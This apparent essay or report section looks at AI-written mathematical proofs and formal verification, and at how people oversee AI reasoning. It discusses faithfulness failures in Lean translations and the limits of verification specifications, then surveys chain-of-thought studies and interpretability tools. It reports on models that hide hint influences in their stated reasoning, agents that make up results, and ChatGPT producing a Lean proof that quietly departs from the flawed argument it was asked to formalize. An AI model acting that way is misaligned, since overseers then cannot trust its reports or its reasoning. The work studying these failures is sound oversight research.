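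Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. A successful proof makes it unlikely that a statement is too strong, but it doesn't guard against one that is too weak. If the library had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false. But if the list included a group that didn't belong there, the claim that every finite simple group is on it would still be true.

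Long definitions also leave more room for hidden errors. Bastounis and colleagues construct an example from the phrase "the least n for which x + y = n has no solution", where x, y and n are natural numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation into Lean can set n to 0 without raising an error. It can then define r as 1/(n + 1) and prove that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Lean accepts the proof, although the original text defined no number.

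For more complicated equations, no program can decide in every case whether such an n exists. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their result concerns the worst case, and people can't resolve every case either. A translator that reported when it couldn't determine whether the number exists would be good enough for most purposes. The practical danger is that a translator might produce code that compiles instead of reporting that it couldn't determine the answer.

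### Which theorem the code proves

A formal statement can also be correct but express a different theorem from the paper's main one. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested that the code for another paper, on the homotopy hypothesis, has the same problem.

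OpenAI had never claimed that Lean checked the headline result. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some of the formal proofs were incomplete. A reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean code could wrongly assume that Lean has checked the headline result.

Published counts for the release differ because people counted different things. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) repeats a figure of 377 results, which is probably a slightly different count of the families. Buzzard estimates that 45% of the papers, or about 325 of the 722, came with Lean code. That fits with his figure of 290 theorems if several papers can support one theorem.

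OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors, and it soon withdrew three such papers. Nagashima (2026) explains in *ProofStudio* that a sign error had invalidated one argument and two proofs that depended on it. A formal proof would have caught that error, but readers could not have told from it which theorem in a paper it covered. A release should therefore give the number of each theorem that Lean has checked.

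Sometimes the official statement of a problem is looser than the question people have in mind. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI said it had resolved the Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow by proving statements C and D of the official version. Its result concerns a fluid that starts at rest and breaks down in finite time. A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, and the official wording of statement C allows a smooth outside force. Many mathematicians also want to know what happens without an outside force, and even a perfect translation of statement C into Lean would not address that question. Torres lists a separate attempt at it, still incomplete, from late November 2026.

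### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

People often want to use a formal proof to check a written one. Bastounis and colleagues show how this can fail. They took a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of it. The proof factors the expression as

(x − 1)(x + 1)²

and says that both factors are nonnegative. When x is 0, this product is −1, but the original expression is 1, so the factorization is wrong. Asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who heard only that Lean had accepted "the proof" would have thought that the faulty argument was sound.

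This is a predictable result of revising code until the kernel accepts it. If the written argument contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by producing code that departs from the argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found two less obvious differences between the written paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on fluids. In one lemma, the paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. Both arguments sum an infinite series, and the extra derivative makes the terms of Lean's series shrink faster. The Lean code also bounds the effect of pressure differently, with an extra quantity, because it derives the bound by a different method.

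Neither difference casts doubt on the final theorem, which Lean proves from its own weaker bounds. Bastounis and colleagues accept this and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician reusing the bound with m + 4 derivatives would have to rely on the written argument alone.

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has similar differences. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had one AI agent compare parts of the Lean code with the published papers and a second agent challenge the first one's report. The final statement has the right conditions on a, b and c. But the proof depends on showing that certain curves are "modular", and the code defines this by matching two lists of numbers, while a standard survey defines it geometrically. Asher found no proof in the code connecting the two definitions, and established no mathematical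 error in either version.

AI systems can help people find such differences as well as create them. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the two passages on fluids, it described each mismatch and pointed to the relevant code in under four minutes. People could then compare the passages, which is much easier than searching the whole proof.

### When the display misleads

A reader can misunderstand a statement that is correct and complete, because of how the software displays it. Lean accepts this theorem:

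```
theorem twoFlips : (1 + 1 : Fin 2) = 0 := rfl
```

In Lean, the type `Fin 2` contains only the numbers 0 and 1, and addition wraps around, so `1 + 1 = 0` is true. With its usual settings, Lean displays this statement without the type. If someone types `1 + 1 = 0` back in, Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers, and the statement is false.

Freek Wiedijk called this kind of failure Pollack-inconsistency, after Randy Pollack, who had asked what it takes to believe a machine-checked proof. A proof assistant is Pollack-consistent if it correctly reads back the formulas that it prints. Wiedijk showed that many proof assistants of the time were not, and argued that a small change to their printing code would fix this. In such a case the kernel has not accepted a false theorem, but a person reading the output can believe that it has.

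People who use Lean every day know about the hidden types, but an overseer new to it may not. An AI-written library can also add its own notation. The programs that compared the Riemann theorem with Mathlib's statement avoided the problem by comparing the definitions themselves rather than what Lean displays.

### What proofs about 123 libraries cover

Anthropic and the company Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) that they had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Nobody will read them, so the work's value to a user depends on the specification.

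The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of these programs, once compiled, exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This guarantee is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors.

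The specification leaves out a good deal:

- Whether the output is right. An image library that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy it.
- Parts of a library that the test program never calls, and inputs of 64 megabytes or more.
- Differences between real computers and the mathematical model in the proofs, which describes a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most laptops and servers use other kinds of processor.

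Nagashima notes that Anthropic's own report names the adequacy of the specifications and machine models as limits on what it guarantees.

This specification is also easier to trust because it is narrow. "The program does not crash" means much the same for every library, so people can review the definition once and apply it 239 times. To prove that the libraries give the right answers, somebody would have to write down what each one should compute. Donaldson has found specifications harder to write than suggested by the old argument for formal methods that any practicing engineer can write them because the mathematics is simple. He recommends testing specifications as well as reviewing them, for instance by running them on many random inputs.

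### Guarantees about the physical world

A processor follows its manual closely enough for a mathematical model to be useful. It is much harder to model a hospital or a city. In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson objected to proposals for AI systems with proofs of safe behavior in the physical world. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof is about symbols. It applies to the world only as far as the model and the measurements that go into it are accurate.
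2. The threats that worry people most, such as a newly designed virus, depend on details of human bodies and societies that nobody can model or measure well enough.
3. More capable AI will not quickly solve this, because a shortage of data is not a shortage of intelligence.
4. Anyone can download a mathematical proof and check it, but a proof about a machine also requires someone to inspect the machine, and to keep inspecting it.

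Supporters of such guarantees reply that a model does not have to predict everything. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, for example, would accept a limit on the probability of harm. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who made a similar proposal in 2023, put much of their hope in secure hardware, which is far simpler than a human body. A chip could erase its secret keys when someone tampers with it.

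A robot arm shows what each side gets right. If the arm is two meters long and its base is three meters from a fence, nobody needs to predict its movements to prove that it can't reach a person on the other side. The proof assumes the bolts hold and nobody moves the fence, so someone has to keep checking both. The supporters' reply works well when engineers can make harm physically impossible by a wide margin. It doesn't help much with an AI system that gives advice, because no physical barrier stops people from acting on harmful advice.

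### Turning instructions into checkable facts

A more modest use of formal methods is to check what an AI agent has already done. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, built a system that splits this job between a language model and a solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas hold. One of their examples is a user who asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a $300 hotel from March 15. The check has four steps:

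1. A language model breaks the request into simple facts to look up: whether there is a flight, the total cost, the budget, the arrival date and the check-in date.
2. Ordinary software reads the facts it can find in structured records, such as prices, and the language model extracts the rest.
3. The language model writes the requirements as formulas over these facts, in the verification language Dafny.
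4. The solver evaluates the formulas. The cost is fine, since 750 ≤ 800. The date rule fails, because March 15 is before March 16.

The verdict is right, but the date formula is wrong. It requires check-in on or after the day of arrival, whereas the user asked for check-in on that day. A hotel booked from March 20 would pass, leaving the traveler with nowhere to sleep for four nights. The solver can't detect this error because it has only the formula. A person could find it by comparing the formula with the request, and reading two formulas and five facts is much quicker than reading the agent's full record.

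Zhou and colleagues tested the system on records from seven AI models. This table compares how often the system was right with how often a language model was right when it judged the whole record directly. The judge was Claude Opus 4.5 in both cases, and the ranges cover the seven models.

| What the judge looked for | Language model alone | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe use of tools | 53–72% | 72–84% |
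| Breaches of a user's requirements | 59–74% | 64–82% |
| Made-up results | 61–71% | 90–97% |

With FormalJudge, a model with 7 billion parameters was over 90% accurate at detecting made-up results from a model about ten times its size, which is encouraging for scalable oversight.

But three language models decided the "right" verdicts by majority vote, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge in the table. The scores therefore measure agreement with language models, and a deception that all three missed would count as honest behavior.

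It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from formal proof. A version in which the judge wrote ordinary Python scripts did worse, scoring 70% to 80% on made-up results. Zhou and colleagues argue that scripts cover only particular cases, while proofs cover all of them. But for a single finished record, a script that compares 750 with 800 gets the same answer as a solver. The advantage may come mostly from how FormalJudge breaks the request into facts.

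Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes chooses the wrong requirements or misreads the record. Even a model that gets each fact right 98% of the time gets all of 20 facts right only about 67% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. The solver ignores an agent's excuses, as Zhou and colleagues point out, but a convincing fake document could still mislead the language model that extracts the facts.

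### How people can test a statement

People can test a formal statement in much the same way as they test an instrument, by trying it on cases where they know the answer. One line of Lean exposes the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
example : ¬ fermatWrong := fun h => h 3 0 0 0 le_rfl (by norm_num)
```

The symbol `¬` means "not", and the line proves that the statement fails when n is 3 and the other numbers are 0.

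*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements, includes many tests of this kind. Some confirm that a definition behaves as it should. Others, called regression witnesses, are short proofs that exploit a known flaw in a statement and should stop compiling once someone fixes the flaw. In 2026 the collection's maintainers closed a loophole in the Navier–Stokes statement that involved an empty domain. They also removed a version that joined several of the official alternatives with "or", but somebody reintroduced it a month later. Joining them this way makes the problem trivial, because either every smooth flow stays smooth or some flow does not, and one can prove that without learning anything about fluids.

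Another test is to prove consequences that should follow. A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in order, but a program that always returns an empty list would meet it. The sorting example in Nagashima therefore also requires every item to appear as often in the output as in the input. For a list of numbers, someone can then prove that only one output meets both requirements, which rules out any further loophole of this kind. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so if someone can prove that the group in Tau Ceti has a different number, the definition is wrong.

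Two people can also formalize the same idea separately and prove that their versions are equivalent. Mathlib does something like this for Fermat's Last Theorem, with a proof that the versions for natural numbers, integers and rational numbers are equivalent. A mistake in one version would probably have made the proof fail. The method is weaker if two copies of one AI model write both versions, because they may misread the source in the same way.

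AI systems can do some of the reviewing. In *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares each formal statement with the source document and sends it back for revision until it passes. The software then locks the statement before any proof attempt, so the system can't make its job easier by changing the claim. This is a sensible precaution, but the reviewer can be wrong. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta claimed that 56% of the target statements in one book were done. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who looked at that book and could not find a single statement without a fatal error.

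Overseers therefore still need to be able to read formal statements. Nagashima built ProofStudio, a website where people can try five proof assistants without installing anything, partly to help them learn. So far, one doctoral student has used it informally to learn Lean, and nobody has measured whether it makes people better at spotting a wrong statement.

A library that people have reviewed saves most of this work. Thousands of later results use Mathlib's basic definitions, so a mistake in one of those definitions would probably have caused problems in later results. The Riemann hypothesis takes one word to state in Lean because others have already reviewed the definitions behind it. Specialists could also review the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups, which would benefit everyone who used those definitions afterwards.

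## Whether people can learn what the machine found

By late November 2026, mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The missing-tools view predicts that people will eventually master such a proof and use its ideas without the machine's help. Mathematicians have had only two weeks to study the Riemann proof, so it provides little evidence for or against this prediction. Chess and Go players have had much longer to learn from machines.

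### From a proof to a textbook

The mathematician Terence Tao uses "digestion" for the work by which a community explains, absorbs and reworks a proof after someone finds it. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he asks what mathematicians really want when they try to solve problems. He begins with the simplest answer, to solve as many as possible, and adds a condition each time he sees how people could meet the goal without making progress. He ends with five stages:

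1. Generation: someone finds a proof.
2. Verification: people or proof assistants confirm that it is correct.
3. Exposition: someone explains it so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. Acceptance: other mathematicians digest the result and use it in their own work.
5. Absorption into standard theory, which Tao calls canonicalization: mathematicians find the natural setting for the result, replace its first proof with the right one and teach it to students.

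Mathematicians could once use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of all five stages, because whoever solved a hard problem usually understood the solution, explained it to others and trained students in the new technique. AI systems can now complete the first stage without the others. Tao cites a trial in which experts judged AI solutions to ten research problems whose answers nobody had posted online. For seven of the ten, at least one of four AI systems produced a solution that passed, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

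Proof assistants speed up verification too, but the later stages depend on experts' time. Referees are mostly unpaid volunteers, and Tao argues that authors and their tools cannot get a proof accepted on their own. He expects proofs to pile up before each of the later stages, which he calls "proof indigestion". OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts. Hardly anyone can digest one every working day, and even at that pace a mathematician would need almost three years to finish.

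Tao expects AI systems to get better at exposition, so the third stage may not lag for long. In the fourth stage, people have to do the learning themselves, though AI tutors could shorten it. Tao considers the fifth stage the slowest and most valuable, and points out that AI systems themselves learned from the theories it produced.

### Writing that hides the hard part

According to Tao, AI-written mathematics has nearly perfect grammar and formatting, but it often explains trivial points at length and the new ideas too briefly. The enormous document that Alpöge held back is an extreme case. Its first theorem began with the statement that a real number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2.

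Better writing could also hide which parts of a proof are difficult. People who have struggled with a proof tend to leave signs of it, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers who notice them know to slow down. Tao worries that an AI system will remove these signs along with the typing errors, so that routine steps and difficult ones look equally easy. He illustrates the value of difficult reading with a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he had covered in frustrated notes as a young man. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

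This is one very gifted reader's experience, and readers who gave up on Bourgain's work might have had a different one. But an overseer with an hour to check a long argument does need to know which parts to focus on. AI companies could help by publishing the failed attempts. If a system needed 400 tries to prove one lemma and only one to prove the next, readers would at least know which was harder for the system. Tao notes that it is hard to see how AI systems reached a solution, especially when companies keep the details secret.

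### Three results from one day

The Riemann proof was one of three results that Alpöge announced on November 20, two of them with other mathematicians. Tao listed them from most to least digested in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

- Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that a smooth flow of an ideal fluid, one without internal friction, can break down in finite time. With heavy use of AI, they wrote a proof that people can read.
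- Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for fluids with internal friction and no outside force, the case that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had left open. Tao found the strategy clear. A computer constructs an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a further argument shows that an exact solution lies close to it. He thought the paper still needed proper writing.
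- The Riemann proof existed only in Lean, and Tao expected its digestion to take some time.

All three results have Lean proofs, so the ranking reflects how well people understand the results, not how certain the results are. A readable argument can also be wrong. Torres reports that on the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, helped by its readability.

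Tao saw one advantage for anyone studying the Riemann proof: they can ask its human author, Alpöge, about it. This helps less than usual, because Claude was more expert than Alpöge in parts of the argument.

### What readers can follow so far

People with no training can now learn what the Riemann hypothesis means. On the website *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), they move sliders and watch how the zeta function turns inputs into outputs. Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 wrote the site at the request of Casey Dunn of Yale.

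The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, goes further and divides the argument into 14 components. It allows a reader with some university mathematics to follow the end of the proof. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to certain sums over the primes. If the zero has real part β, the height of its wave grows like y^β as the numbers y get larger. The hypothesis therefore says that no wave grows faster than y^0.5, or √y. In simplified form, the proof rules out a faster one as follows:

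1. Suppose that some zero had real part 0.6. Its wave would grow like y^0.6.
2. A long argument in number theory shows that a suitable combination of these sums stays below y^0.55 throughout certain ranges of numbers, from Y to Y^1.5. Such ranges exist for arbitrarily large Y.
3. The combination has positive weights, which prevent the contribution of this zero from canceling out. Each range is long enough for the wave to rise and fall many times.
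4. The ratio of y^0.6 to y^0.55 is y^0.05, which grows without limit, although slowly. (It reaches 10 when y is 10^20.) Sooner or later the wave would break through the ceiling, which contradicts step 2.
5. The same argument works for any real part above 0.5. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs every nontrivial zero below 0.5 with one above it, so all of them have real part exactly 0.5.

Lean has checked separately that a bound like the one in step 2 implies the hypothesis. Almost all the difficulty is in step 2, where the proof uses chains of about √x theta lifts (constructions that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another), along with several other advanced theories. A reader of the atlas can learn what step 2 contributes without learning why it is true.

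Rubinstein has tried to explain more of that step in the language of classical number theory. He wrote a guide to the proof with Claude, Codex and Gemini as a study aid. It had 164 pages on November 21 and 265 a day later. The guide works through the simplest case in full and derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

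Even so, the guide is useful, because specialists can study thirteen separate statements more easily than one enormous proof. Lean's check of the original proof doesn't guarantee that the guide states all thirteen correctly. If each statement independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all thirteen were correct would be about 51%.

Other aids help readers navigate the code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is a map with one rectangle for each of the 175,187 modules, which readers can click to see the module's code. A classifier assigns each module to a field of mathematics, but its labels match a language model's reading only about half the time. Such a map can show where most of the code is, but not why any of it is necessary.

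For much simpler theorems, Naskręcki (2026) has built a browser tool that lets readers trace what each result depends on and switch between exact formulas and shorter notation. This is close to what Engelbart imagined in 1962, a large argument that people examine one view at a time. The tool covers arithmetic, and how well the approach would work on a proof the size of Alpöge's is uncertain.

### What shortening the proof achieved

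Volunteers started trying to trim the Riemann proof as soon as it appeared. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that they found the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of them missing from Mathlib. Deleting everything the main theorems don't use would have removed at most about 8%, and the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile.

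Sernau's version, which is 99.5% shorter, required rethinking the proof. He told other users that he had replaced defined terms with their full definitions, turning the proof into one long argument. This exposed repetition that had been spread across separate files. He simplified the argument and then organized it into definitions again. Some parts needed new mathematics, including one that had involved Vandiver's conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers.

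The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. The compact edition takes one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer if Mathlib is already compiled, so many more people can check the result themselves.

A shorter proof is not necessarily easier to understand. The readable edition comes with a guide and many comments, whereas only one file in the original had any comments. Reading its 300,000 lines at ten seconds each would take about five months of full-time work. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while Sernau and his colleagues gave direction and advice. According to Jay, no mathematician had read the new proof in full by November 26, and no paper accompanied it.

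Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to a written proof of fewer than 1,300 pages. That estimate uses Alpöge's original figure of 250,000 pages for the whole proof, which Landymore reports Alpöge later called a joke. With the corrected figure of 60,000, the same calculation gives about 310 pages. The true length would probably be greater, since each line of the compact code contains more of the argument, but specialists sometimes manage proofs of several hundred pages.

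On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Many people clearly want to understand the proof, but Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

A counterexample can be much easier to start digesting. The Jacobian conjecture, which a counterexample refuted in July 2026, is about maps built from polynomials, such as

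(x, y) → (x, y + x²)

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how it stretches areas or volumes near each point. For this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses it, as (x, y − x²) does here. A person or a computer can confirm a counterexample by calculating the determinant and checking that two different points land in the same place. The map and the two points are a witness, like Cole's factors. When Tao set out to understand the counterexample, he could calculate with the map directly. But the witness alone doesn't show why such a map exists or how to find others.

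### Chess grandmasters and AlphaZero

The best controlled evidence that experts can learn concepts from a machine is a 2025 *PNAS* study by Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues. They looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and then tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

AlphaZero's network represents each position as a list of numbers, z. The researchers compared positions from a line of play that the program preferred, z⁺, with positions from a worse line that it had considered, z⁻. They searched for a list of weights v for which

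v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

so that the weighted total was at least as high along the better line. Each such v is a candidate for a concept that AlphaZero uses when choosing a plan.

Many candidate concepts might be meaningless or already familiar to people, so the researchers applied two filters. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in new ones. To test for novelty, they checked whether the concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

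The four grandmasters first tried to solve chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts, without help. They then studied puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a verbal definition of any concept. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones, though by very different amounts.

Four players are too few to show how large the effect is. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16. Practice with the format could also have helped, and a comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles would have shown by how much. Even so, the study is more relevant to overseers than a test of whether people like an explanation, because the players had to apply what they had learned to new positions without the machine.

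### Go after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from many more players over a longer time. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In a 2023 study in *PNAS*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a later program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' moves improved markedly after programs surpassed people. Players also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these tended to be better than the new moves of earlier years.

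A Go program scored the moves, so players could have raised their scores by memorizing moves that such programs rate highly. The increase in new moves suggests that they learned more than a fixed list. Although people have improved, they still play worse than the programs, and a professional who has learned a program's opening may be unable to judge its next surprising move.

People have also learned from a machine how to find another machine's mistakes. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program without a computer's help during play. Researchers had trained a second program to look for the first one's weaknesses, and Pelrine learned to use a strategy it found. This is encouraging for an overseer, because Pelrine needed only one idea that exposed an error, rather than an understanding of Go that matched the program's. He could tell that the idea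 had worked because he won.

### Asking authors to explain their work

Tao suggests that people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, correct talk on it at an expert level. By this rule, a formal proof that no person can properly explain is still incomplete. The rule is easier to apply than the standards of Thurston or De Toffoli and Duede, because an audience can tell whether a speaker answers its questions.

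STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a similar test for 2027. Every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. A video is weaker evidence than a talk with questions, since an author could rehearse a script that an AI system wrote. But it requires someone to spend time with the argument, and reviewers can see which parts the author avoids.

A harder test would require something that isn't in the script. For example, the Lean theorems don't cover Dedekind zeta functions, a larger family for which mathematicians expect a similar result. Someone who understood the proof should be able to predict, before asking Claude, which steps would carry over and which would need a new idea.

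### The ideas that nobody teaches

The early work on the Riemann proof mostly favors the missing-tools view. Most of the proof's length turned out to be avoidable, and the atlas already makes the last part of the argument accessible. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, reports that mathematicians have so far found no fundamentally new kind of mathematics in it. If that is right, the proof isn't an example of McGinn's cognitive closure. It is difficult because it draws on an exceptionally wide range of existing theories. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described it as using most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A person can learn any one of these theories, but probably not all of them before the next such proof arrives.

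The fixed-limits view is therefore better supported on time than on concepts. AI systems produced a 265-page guide and a rewritten proof within five days of the release, but no one has shown that people learn any faster as a result. AI also wrote much of the explanation, so readers may pick up its mistakes unless they check it against the Lean code.

The chess results leave out the concepts most likely to support the fixed-limits view. Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters only concepts that a weaker program had managed to learn. That was a sensible use of four experts' time, but we can't use the study to estimate what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn. The historical record has the same bias, because people write textbooks about the ideas they managed to understand. Inventing words for machine concepts would not remove this bias if researchers kept only the words that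 made sense to them.

A fairer test would pick concepts at random from a system without filtering for teachability, give experts months to learn them, and measure how many they could use unaided on new problems. The concepts would still have to affect the system's choices, or the experts would be studying noise. Researchers could repeat the test with stronger systems. If the share of concepts experts could learn held steady, that would support the missing-tools view, while a drop despite better teaching would support fixed limits.

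## Tools for reading a model's own reasoning

A proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it. With a recommendation, however, an overseer can seldom check everything relevant to it, and so has to rely partly on the system having taken the right factors into account.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system which of two scanners to buy. The system recommends scanner A and gives two good reasons, both true: it costs less to run, and its manufacturer has engineers nearby. But the system favors whichever scanner the request mentions first. If the hospital had mentioned scanner B first, the system would have recommended it for its sharper images and longer warranty, which are also real advantages. Checking the argument would not reveal this bias, because the argument is sound. Swapping the order would reveal it, but only someone who already suspected that the order mattered would think to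 try.

An overseer might get that suspicion from the chain of thought a model writes as it works, or from interpretability, the study of what a trained model's internal parts represent and do.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

We can expect a chain of thought to reveal some of a model's reasoning because the model needs the text for long calculations. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token passes through a fixed number of processing stages, called layers. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, studies a small model with 18 layers. A calculation with hundreds of steps, each depending on the last, does not fit into 18 layers, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. These written results are part of the calculation, like the partial products in long multiplication.

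A preference for the first item on a list takes hardly any calculation, so a model can act on it without writing anything down. To measure how often models omit such influences, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors answer D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

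Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the hint's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. In the same year, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint and found lower rates of 39% for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Further training that rewarded only correct answers made a model mention hints more often at first, but the rate leveled off below 30%.

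How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A model that usually acknowledges harmful hints may therefore still not mention a helpful one, and an overseer who saw only a correct answer and a tidy argument would not know that the model had been given the answer.

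Models' written reasoning also omits influences that no experimenter planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes tests with pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one film came out before another and whether the second came out before the first. Some models answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. They evidently leaned towards "yes" but never mentioned this in their arguments. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this way on 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 0.04% when it reasoned at length.

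These experiments mostly involve influences that a model can act on without working through intermediate steps. In 2025 Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tried hints too complicated to use without such steps. The models nearly always wrote the steps out. A chain of thought is therefore good evidence about reasoning that the model could not have done without it, but poor evidence about simple biases like the hospital's. As models learn to do more between one token and the next, less of their reasoning will probably require a chain of thought.

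Overseers can also test whether a chain of thought mattered. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted a mistake. If changing a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. It helps to see the reasoning as well as the final answer, since a model can mention an influence in one and omit it from the other. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this discrepancy in open-weight models.

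The strongest models' reasoning is still readable, at least to people the developers allow to see it. Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 "with visible reasoning" before releasing it. This shows that there is text to read, but not how much of it is accurate, and the percentages above come from models that are now far behind the frontier.

How developers train a model also affects how reliable its chain of thought is. If graders can see the reasoning, training rewards reasoning that graders like, whether or not it led to the answer. Chua and Evans found some evidence that training against such graders makes models less likely to describe what influenced them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, thezvi writes that the company had exposed chains of thought to this kind of pressure "quite a lot".

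### Tracing an answer through the model

Interpretability researchers don't have to rely on what a model writes about itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compare their tools to a microscope and use them on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Their method has five main steps:

1. Each layer of the model contains thousands of neurons, units that each output a single number. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a replacement model that imitates the neurons' combined output using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time.
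2. They label a feature by reading texts that activate it. A feature that responds to Austin, Houston and the Alamo might get the label "Texas".
3. They give the model a prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature pushes other features, and the final answer, up or down.
4. They remove the weak connections and group related features together. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
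5. They return to the original model, suppress or swap a group of features, and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. They settle the labels and groups before making these measurements.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It could have memorized the phrase, or it could have worked out the state first. In simplified form, the graph looked like this:

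```
Dallas  -->  Texas  --+
                      +-->  say "Austin"
capital  -------------+
```

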